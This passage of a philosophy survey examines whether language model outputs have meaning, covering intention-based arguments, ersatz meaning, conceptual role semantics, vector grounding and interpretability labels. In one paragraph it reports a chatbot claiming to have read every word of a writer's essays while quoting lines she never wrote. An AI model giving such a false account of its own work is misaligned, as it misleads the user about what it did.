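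Hattiangadi and Schoubye share the worry about training on text alone, but their argument from ambiguity doesn't need it. Even if a model's word "bat" were connected to both animals and sports equipment, something would still have to determine which one it meant on each occasion. A camera wouldn't help, because the model could recognise both kinds of bat in photographs and still have no intention about either when it prints the word. Their conclusion also differs from that of Bender and Koller, who deny that a model can learn what words mean. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that this is a different question from whether the model's words refer.

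### Implicit beliefs and intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the attitudes required by the first premise can be implicit, which would allow a child who uses "bat" correctly to have them without having the concept of a convention. An explicit attitude is a thought that is made up of concepts and that its owner can put into words. An implicit belief about a system is a set of internal units that correspond to the system's parts and whose properties vary systematically with those of the parts.

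The internal units of Sita's implicit beliefs about English are her concepts. She has one for each word she understands, so she has two for "bat", which counts as two words with the same spelling. Each concept models what its word contributes to the truth or falsity of a sentence. An implicit intention is a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. If Sita's thought that a flying mammal is stuck in the window leads her to say "A bat is stuck in the window", that connection is her intention to communicate that thought.

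These definitions make the second premise a claim about mechanism. A researcher could use probes to look for separate states that correspond to the animal and the equipment, then change each one to see whether it helps produce the word. By definition, an implicit intention leads to the word, so she needs an activation from before the model outputs "bat", not the one at "bat".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye are among the firmest critics of the idea that a model's outputs have meaning, but their first premise supplies a version of the linking premise. If a model had the right kind of state, that state would be constitutively relevant to the meaning of its output.

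Interpretability could therefore undermine the second premise, but probably not by itself. Sita's implicit intention begins with a thought about a flying mammal. A researcher would need a theory of content as well as an experiment to show that a model's internal state is such a thought.

### Five claims about how models work

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise with five claims about language models. Some are largely empirical, while others depend on philosophical assumptions that no measurement could test.

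Hattiangadi and Schoubye first claim that tokenising loses the units of meaning. In byte pair encoding, a common method, the tokeniser starts from single characters and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together. With English text, it is likely to produce "ee" and "ea" but not "aa". The resulting tokens reflect frequency and often don't match meaningful words or parts of words. This empirical claim is largely correct. They infer that the model has lost even the information about which units are meaningful, but later layers might recover it. Stone and Stojnić point out that human listeners do something similar, since speech is continuous and "I want a racket" can sound like "I want to rack it".

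The claim that "bat" has one vector whatever it means is also empirical. It is true only of the input embedding, so experiments have to show whether later activations separate the two senses. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye also make the philosophical claim that even if the tokens matched English words perfectly, the vectors would still have infinitely many possible interpretations. This seems to apply equally to patterns of activity in a brain, so we need a theory that explains why Sita's brain states have one interpretation and not another in any case. It is an open question whether that theory would also cover a network.

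Hattiangadi and Schoubye also claim that a transformer can't know whether its vectors encode language or the brain activity of a fish. They point out that engineers train transformers on images, protein data and brain scans as well as text, and that in each case the network operates only on vectors. The same architecture does work for all these kinds of data, but a network trained on proteins and a network trained on English have different weights. An experiment could test whether a particular language model has states that distinguish English from computer code or protein sequences. It is a philosophical question whether such a state would represent English as a language or just as one kind of sequence.

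Their fourth claim is that, because developers train a model to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs it has are about token statistics, and its only implicit intention is to predict the next token. Hattiangadi and Schoubye contrast the model with Sita, who knows how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She remembers that the F train goes from Roosevelt Avenue to West 4th Street, near the university, and tells the person who asked. They say the model has only stored how likely the tokens "Ja", "ck" and "son" are to occur with other tokens.

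The training objective doesn't by itself determine what the network learns in order to meet it. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, yet it produced people who can have beliefs about trains. A model might predict directions better by storing something like a map of the subway, and researchers can look for one. If they found it, whether the map was about the subway or only about the tokens would be a philosophical question.

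Lastly, they object that sampling is random. Sita can choose among several ways to put her belief, but they all express the same claim, while the tokens available to a model may lead to answers that contradict one another. How often this happens depends on the probabilities. If the network gives two tokens scores that differ by d, and the temperature is T, the ratio of the lower probability to the higher is

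e^(−d/T)

Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention a temperature of 0.8 as about the best setting. At that temperature, if two candidate tokens' scores differ by 2, the lower-scoring one has about an 8 per cent chance of being chosen. If they differ by 10, its chance is about 4 in a million. These scores are invented, but they show that the random step may have almost no effect on which claim a model makes, even if it often affects the wording. At a temperature of zero the program always takes the most probable token, and it would be strange if that setting were what gave the output a meaning. Whether any amount of randomness rules out an intention is a philosophical question.

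Stone and Stojnić reject the first premise but think that the second is probably true, for different reasons. Developers train chatbots with a reward model that scores text, and nothing guarantees that it will consistently give higher scores to texts that convey a particular claim. It might give higher scores to texts that contain certain words. A person who forms an intention also usually commits to a course of action, which restricts what she considers afterwards, and it isn't clear that a chatbot's choices involve such a commitment. These points give some reason to doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions in the ordinary sense. They are weaker objections to the idea that a model has implicit intentions, which require only a connection from a representation to behaviour.

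### Meaning by pretence

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that people can learn a lot from a language model's outputs even if the outputs are meaningless, because readers supply the meaning themselves. Suppose an ant's trail happens to spell out "A bat is stuck in the window." A reader who knows how the trail got there will still automatically read it as being about an animal or sports equipment, depending on which comes to mind. She is in effect pretending that a competent English speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this ersatz meaning.

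The same pretence can be useful with a chatbot. If a user asks whether any mammals can fly and it outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly", she will take "bat" to mean the animal. That reading makes the output relevant to her question and is much more likely to teach her something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that she would be wise to choose it, but that there is no fact about what "bat" means here. On their view, a user who took it to mean the sports equipment would be choosing unwisely, but she wouldn't be misunderstanding anything.

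This is hard to reconcile with what they say about "tall". They allow that a model's use of the word can have a definite comparison class if it is "piggy-backing" on the user's prompt. So if a user asks whether Malik is tall for a five-year-old, the answer "Malik is quite tall" may take its comparison class from the question. But a question about flying mammals seems to supply the sense of "bat" just as well. Perhaps they could say that the user's intention supplies the comparison class in Malik's case, but a user who asks about flying mammals has a relevant intention too.

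Stone and Stojnić object that ersatz meaning makes it awkward to criticise chatbots. They discuss a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT about some of her essays. It claimed to be reading every word, then quoted lines she had never written. The natural criticism is that its claims were false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that the claims were false on the most natural interpretation, which is how they describe hallucinations. This wording is clumsy but workable, so the objection shows only that their view is inconvenient.

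### Settling a reading without an intention

Slips of the tongue provide a better reply. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae" instead. Stone and Stojnić note that this is false and that she would lose the point. Her word meant rats, so a word can have its ordinary meaning even when its producer did not intend to use it.

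Stone and Stojnić explain this by how people produce speech. The concept of a dog activates the entry for "dog" in a speaker's mental vocabulary, and some of the activation spreads to related entries such as "cat" and "bone". The most active entry controls which sounds the speaker makes, and sometimes it is the wrong one. On their account, that entry also determines which word the speaker has used, and the word's meaning comes from its history and conventions.

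The theory also explains why Sita was wrong about the window, since the entry for the animal led her to say "bat". Her mistake supports the idea that something inside the speaker matters, but it doesn't show that an intention does. Stone and Stojnić argue that language models select words in a similar way, and they cite strong evidence that models encode fine-grained word senses. If they are right, internal facts could help determine which "bat" a chatbot printed, even though the chatbot intends nothing.

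Stone and Stojnić explain pronouns through the conventions that connect sentences in a conversation. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" is Phil if Liz poked him as a result of the tickling, and Stanley if the sentence compares what Phil and Liz did. In their view, the connection between the clauses determines who "him" refers to, so the speaker doesn't need a further intention about the pronoun.

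They test this with a sentence from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People find the sentence defective and hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, although a reference to Thatcher would make sense. Even if the speaker explains that she meant Thatcher, people still can't readily hear it that way. Stressing "her" makes that reading available, but it also changes the connection between the clauses. If a speaker's intention could settle what any pronoun refers to, the explanation should have made the Thatcher reading available without the stress.

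The example is good evidence that convention can overrule an intention, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye already accept this. They need intentions when convention allows more than one reading, as with Phil and Stanley. Stone and Stojnić treat the two readings as different underlying structures with the same words. Something must still determine which structure a chatbot's sentence has, and if the earlier conversation doesn't, they would probably have to appeal to how the model produced the sentence.

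In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton challenges the need for intentions more broadly. The philosopher Paul Grice thought that a speaker means something only if she intends to produce a response in her audience, intends them to recognise that intention, and intends their recognition to help produce the response. A two-year-old who points at a cookie and says "want" does not have this set of intentions, but people understand her. This is a problem for Grice's analysis. It is less of a problem for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because the child's desire for the cookie leads her to say the word, and that may be enough for an implicit intention.

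Leighton also mentions someone who absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining" on a note without wanting to tell anybody anything. A passer-by can read it and take an umbrella. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the writer's thought about rain still led to the words, or that the passer-by supplies an ersatz meaning. The second answer seems less natural here than for an ant's trail, since the writer knew English and wrote the note in it.

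The intention might also belong to someone other than the model. As Leighton observes, a person who asks a chatbot to draft an email has something to communicate, and when she sends the draft, her intention can settle what its ambiguous words mean. But if she asks the chatbot what is stuck in the window, she doesn't know the answer, so she has no intention that could settle what "bat" means in the reply. The designers' intention that the chatbot give true answers, which *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* relies on, is too general to settle whether the word means the animal or the piece of equipment. No engineer decided that the chatbot should print "bat", whereas someone worked out the wording of a bank's form letter in advance (the contrast is Stone and Stojnić's).

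## The views that internal role or function helps fix the meaning

Even if nobody, including the model, intended anything by the chatbot's word "bat", the model's internal states might help give the word a meaning. Philosophers have two well-developed theories of how a state could have content without any intention behind it. According to conceptual role semantics, a state's content depends on its relations to the system's other states. According to teleosemantics, it depends on what evolution, learning or training shaped the state to do. On either theory, interpretability researchers study facts that help constitute the content of internal states, but linking that content to the meaning of the printed word takes a further argument.

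### Meaning as a place among other concepts

Bender and Koller assumed that a system can't learn what words mean without some access to things outside language. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that words can have meaning without reference. "Unicorn" and "dragon", for instance, differ in meaning though neither refers to anything. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they also hold that concepts such as justice, prime number and quark have no direct basis in perception. On this view, the meaning of these concepts lies largely in their relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text.

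The conceptual role of an expression or internal state is the part it plays in inference and in relation to other states. Sita's concept of the flying mammal leads her from "That is a bat" to "That is a mammal" and "That is alive", while her concept of the sports equipment leads her from the same sentence to "Someone made that". According to conceptual role theories, these connections make each concept the one it is.

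Piantadosi and Hill infer that nobody can tell what a model's states mean from its architecture, training data or training objective, and that one has to examine how the states relate to each other. If they are right, several of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's arguments rely on the wrong kind of fact. Those arguments appeal to the facts that a transformer could also process the brain activity of a fish and that developers trained it to predict tokens, but neither fact determines how its states relate to each other. *Agentic Large Language Models* attributes a similar view to Ellie Pavlick, who argues that researchers should study the representations themselves instead of relying on thought experiments alone. Such studies could show which meanings the states have if conceptual role semantics is true, but not whether it is true.

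The evidence that Piantadosi and Hill cite concerns similarity. Researchers often measure how similar two vectors are by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

In the toy model, the average activation for the animal sense of "bat" was (3, 1, 2). Suppose the activation for "owl" is (2, 1, 2) and the one for "racket" is (−1, 2, −1). The cosine between the activations for the animal sense and "owl" is 0.98, while the cosine between those for the animal sense and "racket" is −0.33. People would also say that a bat is more like an owl than like a racket. With enough words, a researcher can compute how closely the model's similarities follow human ratings. Millière and Buckner report that even the older programs that gave each word a single vector produced similarities that correlated significantly with such ratings.

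But similarity is only part of a conceptual role. Millière and Buckner note that conceptual role semantics traditionally also requires sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't capture the fact that "bat" implies "mammal" but not the reverse. Two vectors can also be close because their words occur in similar sentences, as "hot" and "cold" do, even though neither word implies the other.

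### The rules for "and"

Conceptual role semantics seems most plausible for logical words, since they don't refer to objects. Many of its defenders think that two kinds of rule give the meaning of "and". The introduction rule allows a speaker to combine two sentences she accepts, and the elimination rules allow her to take them apart:

- from A, together with B, infer "A and B"
- from "A and B", infer A
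- from "A and B", infer B

Someone who accepts both "A bat is stuck in the window" and "The window is open" may join them with "and", and someone who accepts the combined sentence may infer either part. To mean conjunction by "and" is to be disposed to use the word in this way.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant, for the sake of argument, that this is the right account of "and" and that language models conform to the rules. They still deny that a model's "and" means anything. The letters A and B are only placeholders, they say, and a device that has nothing to do with language can have the same structure. Their example is an AND-gate, an electronic component with two inputs and one output:

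| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The numbers could stand for false and true, low and high voltage, or dim and bright. So a system can fit the table without representing anything, let alone conjunction.

The table also doesn't settle which logical operation it represents. If 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false", it is the table for "and". If 1 stands for "false" and 0 for "true", the output is true whenever at least one input is true, so it is the table for "or".

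The inference rules do better here because they have a direction. If the combined sentence meant "A or B", a system that inferred A alone from it would be reasoning badly. An interpreter who assumes that the system usually reasons well can therefore rule out "or". This assumption is natural for a person, and perhaps for a chatbot that answers questions about what follows from what, but it makes little sense for an electrical panel.

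Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that "and" could mean conjunction in a model's output only if the parts it joins expressed propositions (claims that can be true or false). They deny that the parts do, because of their earlier argument about intentions, so the AND-gate example gives little independent reason for doubt to someone who rejects that argument. A conceptual role theorist can say that "and", "bat" and "mammal" all get their meanings together, from their places in one large structure, which an AND-gate lacks. This reply depends on whether that structure also fits many different subjects.

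### Structure and a few anchors

In one sense any structure fits almost anything. Suppose a model has n internal states, and a relation R holds between some of them. Take any n objects and use a function f to pair each state with one object. It's then easy to define a relation R′ among the objects that matches R exactly:

R′(f(a), f(b)) if and only if R(a, b)

With ten states and ten objects there are 10!, or 3,628,800, ways to do the pairing, and each of them yields a perfect match.

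The trick works only if R′ can be an arbitrary list of pairs. A defender of conceptual roles can accept only relations that exist whether or not anyone defines them, such as the similarity of red to orange. Suppose four states have the same pattern of similarities as red, yellow, green and blue, spaced evenly around a circle. Of the 24 ways to pair the states with the colours, only 8 preserve which colours are neighbours. If something other than similarity ties one state to red, 2 pairings remain, which differ only in which state is yellow and which is blue. Tying another state to yellow leaves 1. Real colours are not evenly spaced, and uneven spacing can rule out the wrong pairings even if nothing else ties a state to a colour.

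In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that some ties to the world are necessary. Indefinitely many networks of representations are coherent, so something must explain why a system has one that suits our world. Unless this is a miraculous coincidence, they say, at least some of the representations must connect more directly to the world.

Patel and Pavlick describe experiments in which a few examples were enough to align a language model's structure with another structure. They showed models some colour terms along with their RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light that a screen emits. The code for red, for example, is [255, 0, 0]. They then asked for the codes of new colour terms, and GPT-3, the largest model they tested, did well. They also drew small grids out of text characters, with a special character whose position showed the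 meaning of a word such as "left" or "north". GPT-3 could work out other words from a few of these examples, even when the whole grid had been rotated, but the smaller models couldn't.

These results are good evidence that the model had learned the structure of colours and directions. But the anchors were also text. The model received [255, 0, 0] as a string of digits, and the connection between that string and red light is as uncertain as the connection between the word "red" and red light. The experiments show that a model can match one structure to another from a few examples, but this doesn't determine what either structure is about.

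Other researchers compared the internal states directly with something outside the text. Liétard and colleagues trained probes on these states to predict the coordinates of cities and whether two countries share a border. The probes did better than chance on every model, and their performance improved with model size. Abdou and colleagues found that the geometry of models' representations of colour terms resembles CIELAB, a colour space whose distances reflect how different colours look to people. Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard found a broader match between the representations of 12 language models trained only on text and those of 14 computer vision models.

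According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Anders Søgaard has used matches of this kind to defend a bolder internalism that covers all expressions, not just logical ones. He observes that the vectors have nearly the same structure across different languages, perceptual spaces and physical spaces. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the AND-gate objection applies here too. The objection is fair for a match between two languages, since two invented languages could match each other without being about anything. It's less convincing for a match with human colour vision or the map of the world, because a coincidence on that scale is hard to believe. The obvious explanation is that people who could see colours and travel between cities wrote the training text. But this explanation appeals to the history of the text, so it doesn't rely on structure alone.

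To apply conceptual role semantics to the chatbot's "bat", a researcher would have to show that the associated internal state leads to the right further states. Finding a direction labelled "flying mammals" would not be enough. For instance, strengthening the state should make the model more likely to conclude that the thing in the window is alive, and combining it with a state for "not" should block that conclusion. Her linking premise would be that a word in the output gets its meaning from the conceptual role of the associated state.

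Putnam's speaker believes exactly the same things about elms and beeches, so his two concepts have nearly the same role. This premise then has the odd consequence that his two words have nearly the same meaning, although they refer to different trees. It would also make meaning private, because two models that connected "bat" to somewhat different inferences would mean somewhat different things by it, whatever the conventions of English. Some philosophers avoid these results by dividing a word's meaning into two parts, a conceptual role in the speaker and a reference that depends on facts outside the speaker. The linking premise then only has to be that the associated state supplies the role.

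Some versions of internalism give reason to doubt that a language model's output has meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention Noam Chomsky's version, on which the meanings of public words are projections from a private language that an innate language faculty heavily constrains. On this view, a model without such a faculty could have states with rich conceptual roles and still produce nothing meaningful.

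### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 Stevan Harnad imagined a system that knew no language trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up a word would lead only to other words. Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols, and he called the difficulty the symbol grounding problem. Language models compute over vectors, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think these models face the same difficulty, which they call the vector grounding problem. If a model's vectors are connected only to other vectors, it is hard to see how any of them could be about dogs or rainstorms unless people interpret them that way.

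They distinguish five things that people call "grounding". Referential grounding connects a system's representation of dogs to actual dogs. Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensory or motor representations, such as an image of a dog, and relational grounding connects it to other words or concepts, such as "pet" and "furry". In communicative grounding, two speakers make sure they understand each other's use of "dog". Epistemic grounding links the word to stored information, much as the 1970s program MYCIN consulted a database of medical rules to diagnose blood infections.

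They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem. An image in the system's memory, a related word, a conversational partner's concept and a database entry are all representations themselves, so their content also needs to be explained. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

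*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions the emphasis on reference and asks what reference achieves if it isn't evidence that the model understands language. Reference could still do a good deal to determine what a text means. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some internal states, and the outputs they help produce, are about things in the world. If they are right, the chatbot's sentence might be about an animal even if the chatbot understands nothing.

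Their proposal has two conditions. A state must carry information about a thing because of a causal connection between them, which may be long and indirect. Selection through evolution, learning or training must also have kept the state because carrying this information was useful to the system. This teleosemantic theory resembles Millikan's account of words as devices with functions, but here the functions belong to states inside the system.

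Information isn't enough, because it leaves no room for mistakes. Suppose that a state in a model is active on 100 texts, of which 90 are about bats and 10 are about large moths (the figures are invented). Then

P(bat | active) = 0.9
P(bat or moth | active) = 1

If training kept the state because it helped the model deal with texts about bats, the state's function is to carry information about bats, and the 10 moth cases are errors. If content depended only on information, "bat or moth" would be the better candidate, and the state would never be wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière give a similar example of function from the brain. Neurons in visual area V1 have the function of detecting edges because natural selection favoured them for doing so, and a neuron that fires when there is no edge misrepresents what is there.

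### What training could select for

The causal condition is easier to meet. People who see dogs and live through elections write about them, so the text carries information about dogs and elections, and the model can acquire it. The model's connection to these things is indirect, but most people also know about quarks and ancient cities only through books, diagrams and other people. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a 2026 post about *The Vector Grounding Problem*, admit that a language model still differs substantially from people because it depends completely on human intermediaries.

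The selection condition is harder, because developers first train a model to predict text, and the most useful information for that may be about the text itself. Suppose that of the sentences saying who proved arithmetic incomplete, 80 per cent name Peano and 20 per cent name Gödel, and nothing in the context helps to predict which. If a model gives "Peano" the probability p, and "Gödel" the rest, its average training loss is

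L(p) = −0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest, at 0.50, when p is 0.8. A model that was 99 per cent sure of the right answer would have a loss of 3.69. So when people often write something false, training favours a state that tracks what they write. If careful authors get the fact right and the context shows who is careful, a state that tracks the fact may still be useful, but only for predicting the text.

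The situation is different when the text can't diverge much from the facts. Records of a board game contain only legal moves, so keeping track of the board helps a model predict them. Experiments on such models have found internal states that encode the board and affect the output. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that prediction alone may be enough for referential grounding in domains like this.

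They are more confident about later training, in which developers adjust a chatbot to be helpful, harmless and accurate. If a rater marks "Gödel" as correct and "Peano" as incorrect, the rating depends on who proved the theorem. States that help the model give true answers persist because they carry information about the world, and so acquire the function of carrying it.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* rejects both parts of this account. It argues that before fine-tuning, a model's features represent only which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world. For example, a rater who wrongly thinks that Peano proved the theorem will reward the wrong answer.

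This is a real difficulty, but the same reasoning may lead to a false conclusion about children. When a child calls a wolf a dog, her father corrects her because of what he believes about the animal, and he would let the mistake pass if he believed it was a dog. Yet nobody concludes that her concept of a dog represents her father's beliefs. One might reply that she also meets dogs for herself, while the model has only its raters. However, some training depends less on raters. When developers reward a model for writing programs that pass a test, the result doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the program. Such training might give some states functions that concern computers or numbers, though it would do little to give states functions that concern bats.

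Schüle thinks that fine-tuning mainly controls the output and leaves the internal representations largely as they were, since earlier GPT models had similar semantic abilities without it. He presents this as contrary to Coelho Mollo and Millière, but the two positions may be compatible. A state can acquire a function by persisting because of the information it carries, even if it formed for another reason. If fine-tuning would have left the state unchanged whatever information it carried, the state has no new function.

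A researcher can't decide between these possibilities by examining only the finished model, because an accidental duplicate of the network would have the same weights but its states would have no functions. She could compare saved copies of the model from different stages of training, or remove the state during fine-tuning and see whether the model earns less reward for accuracy. She would still need to know what the reward depended on.

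### Images and bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that cameras or a robot body are neither necessary nor sufficient to solve the grounding problem, contrary to what many people expect. They imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person perceives and does over a lifetime. Engineers fit it to millions of people at birth and then train a network, the S-model, to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The S-model's representation of the word "football" would have rich connections to the sight of a pitch and the movements of kicking. But like a language model, the S-model would learn only to continue data that people had produced by interacting with the world.

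The case shows that sensorimotor grounding and referential grounding are different. By the same reasoning, a model that takes images as input might represent only patterns of pixels, and a language model in a robot might only translate spoken commands into instructions for a separate program that moves the arms. Adding image input or a robot body does not ensure that training has selected the model's states for carrying information about the world.

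One objection is that the S-model would still be closer to the world than a chatbot. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that its data would contain much more information about the structure of the world, but they treat this as a difference of degree. They also point to newer systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and movements. Training may preserve some states in such a system because they help it choose actions that succeed, in which case the body does contribute, through its part in the training.

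Their argument that images and bodies are not sufficient is more secure than their claim that these aren't necessary. The second claim depends on whether training on text and ratings can meet the selection condition, and *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* denies that it can.

### From functions to words

Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the 2026 post, asked how a language model differs from a PID controller, the kind of device that keeps an oven at a set temperature. Engineers tune a controller, too, so that its internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller has simple representations of temperature, since they don't think content requires a mind. But a controller needn't produce any words, so a theory of what its states represent can't be a complete theory of what a text means.

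Coelho Mollo and Millière connect the content of internal states to the meaning of outputs by speaking of the outputs that states with content help cause. This is too broad to serve as a linking premise, because it would also cover a state that encodes which language the conversation is in. A better premise would be that "bat" is about flying mammals if a state whose function is to carry information about flying mammals controls when the model uses "bat", and if training preserved that connection because it led to correct uses of the word.

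To apply this premise, a researcher would need a probe to show what information the state carries, an intervention to show its effect on the word, and evidence about training to show why the information and the effect both persisted. In a chatbot that can also search databases and run programs, she would have to decide what the state belongs to. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that the content might belong to the language model, to one component, or to a whole loop of steps spread over time.

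They also think that a model's states may have contents that don't match any human concept. Suppose training never rewarded a model for distinguishing bats from flying squirrels, and the state that controls its use of "bat" has the function of tracking both. If this state alone fixed the meaning, the chatbot's sentence about a bat stuck in the window would be true even if the animal were a flying squirrel. Most users would call it false. This suggests that a state's function can at most help fix the meaning of an English word, within limits set by convention, which also limits what a speaker can intend.

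### Reference as a profile

The premises so far connect one state with one word. Joo Yull Rhee, in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks this picture of reference is misleading even for people. Nobody can look into another person's mind and find a link between "Paris" and a city. We judge that a speaker is referring to Paris because she can answer questions about it, distinguish it from other places, accept corrections and return to the topic later. Rhee calls what lies behind these abilities a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, routes of inference, feelings, social uses and practices of correction through which an expression or a whole discourse can converge on something.

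A language model has no memories of Paris, and Rhee doesn't claim that it refers as people do. But people's dealings with the city affect what they write, and training turns relations among words into relations among numbers. The network spreads the resulting profile over many weights and activations, where it may overlap with the profiles of other things, and the context determines which parts become active.

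How this works is easiest to see at the last step of the computation, where the network compares its final activation h with a vector u for each possible next token:

P(w) = exp(h · u(w)) / Σ exp(h · u(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose the vector for "France" is (2, 0) and the vector for "Texas" is (0, 1). After a passage about Paris and the Seine, h might be (2, 1), which gives "France" a score of 4 and "Texas" a score of 1, so "France" is about 20 times as probable. After a passage about Paris and cattle ranches, h might be (0, 3), which gives "France" a score of 0 and "Texas" a score of 3, so "Texas" is about 20 times as probable. These invented numbers show how one name can draw on different profiles without having a separate, permanent link to each city.

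Rhee counts several interpretability findings as indirect evidence for profiles, including features that respond to particular entities, neurons that affect whether a model states a certain fact, and directions related to emotions. A single feature would be weak evidence. A researcher would have a stronger case after showing that many states connected with the French city become active together, that they keep the model on the same topic over several paragraphs, and that intervening on them shifts its descriptions and inferences towards the Texan one. The linking premise would then be that an output refers to whatever the active profile converges on.

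This proposal can't be right if "converges on" means "fits best", because what Luke associates with "Peano" fits Gödel better. Rhee accepts that names inherit their reference through a history of use and offers the profile as an addition to that history. The history can then explain why "Paris" is a name for both cities, and the profile can help explain which one the model is writing about.

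## Whether a labelled internal feature has that content for the model

Theories of meaning that appeal to conceptual roles, functions or referential profiles all give internal states some part in fixing what a word means. To apply any of these theories, a researcher has to know what a particular state represents, but she usually has only a label. The best-known label is "the Golden Gate Bridge feature", which researchers gave to a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. Chalmers (2025) reports in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that texts about the bridge and pictures of it activate this feature, and that the model talked obsessively about the bridge when researchers amplified it. The label fairly describes those texts and pictures, but the feature might represent something else in the model's own processing, or nothing.

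### Two arguments against reading content off the inside

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that interpretability can't reveal a model's thoughts by itself. They still think ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, based on what any user can observe, such as that it understands and answers the question when someone asks for the capital of France. They infer further capacities from observations like this. For instance, they assume that answering complex questions correctly is generally a sign of having reasoned.

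Cappelen and Dever give the example of a race between four people in which exactly two tie. There are 6 ways to choose the pair and 3! = 6 ways to order the pair and the other two runners, so there are 36 possible results. If Claude writes out these steps, the text is some evidence that it reasoned. If the user asks for the number alone and Claude prints "36", a sceptic can object that the steps are missing, because the text doesn't contain them and the inside of the model is just linear algebra. Cappelen and Dever think that nobody should rely on interpretability researchers finding the steps inside the model, because an internal trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for a mental state.

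Cappelen and Dever argue that following a rule doesn't require an internal representation of it. They describe a speaker whose brain contains a module with all the rules of syntax. She rarely uses the module when she talks, and usually takes a sentence she has heard before and swaps some of the words. When her brain is less busy, the module checks these sentences and corrects any shortcut that breaks the rules. Cappelen and Dever think she is following the rules even though a scan of her brain as she spoke would find only the shortcuts. A linguist who corrected her could do the module's job, and so could a community whose practice conforms to the rules. A model might likewise be applying a rule of logic that no probe can find in it.

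This is plausible as an account of which rule someone is following. But the sceptic asked whether the model went through certain steps before it printed "36". A teacher's years of corrections may help to make it true that a boy is adding and not doing some other operation, but they can't make it true that he worked out today's answer if he remembered it. Cappelen and Dever accept that a model could answer from memory, and they treat reasoning as a default assumption that contrary evidence can defeat. Internal findings could supply such evidence. So failing to find a rule is not decisive, but finding one can still show how the model reached an answer. A failed search matters even less to a word's meaning if words inherit their reference from earlier uses, because the chatbot's "bat" could then mean an animal even if nobody ever found a bat feature.

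Cappelen and Dever's second argument concerns labels. Suppose a network identifies animals in photographs. A researcher picks out one neuron and computes the image that activates it most strongly. She sees a dog's snout in the image and concludes that the network recognises dogs partly by detecting their snouts. They object that the image is only a distribution of pixels and that she is the one who calls it a snout. If the network's procedure involves snouts, something about the network has to make the image an image of a snout. They also doubt that the strongest activation is a good guide to content, since what a neuron represents might depend on a more complicated range of activation levels.

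They compare this to discovering that a group of neurons arranged in the shape of Argentina fires whenever someone thinks about Aristotle. That would be bizarre, but it wouldn't show that Argentina had any part in the person's thoughts.

The objection needs some adjustment for language models. Unlike pixels, the passages that activate the bridge feature are about the bridge whatever the researcher thinks, because people wrote them about it. But the feature may not share that content, since it could be responding to something else the passages have in common, such as tourism in San Francisco.

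Cappelen and Dever accept that interpretability data, together with further philosophical argument, may support conclusions about content. Other philosophers have tried to say what that argument would be.

### Information, use and the possibility of error

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and an activation could in principle misrepresent the property. She offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete theory.

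Chalmers finds the first two conditions, information and use, in most theories of mental content. Information concerns a state's causes, and use concerns its effects. He thinks that information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts like addition and democracy, and that use handles those better but often leaves more than one interpretation open. In his view, a theory of content has to allow for error, but the possibility of error doesn't help determine what a state represents. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also leaves misrepresentation off its list of conditions, and objects that Harding's criteria make representation relative to a task.

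The first criterion explains why philosophers should take an interest in probes. On many theories, to represent something is to carry information about it, as smoke does about fire, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that a probe is a way of finding out what information an activation carries. Harding measures it with a standard formula:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about a property Z before seeing the activation h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose "bat" names the animal in half of a set of sentences and the equipment in the other half, so H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe's average loss is never lower than H(Z | h), so if a probe has an average loss of 0.2 bits on new sentences, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the sense of "bat". A probe with a high loss proves little, because it may have missed information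 in the activations.

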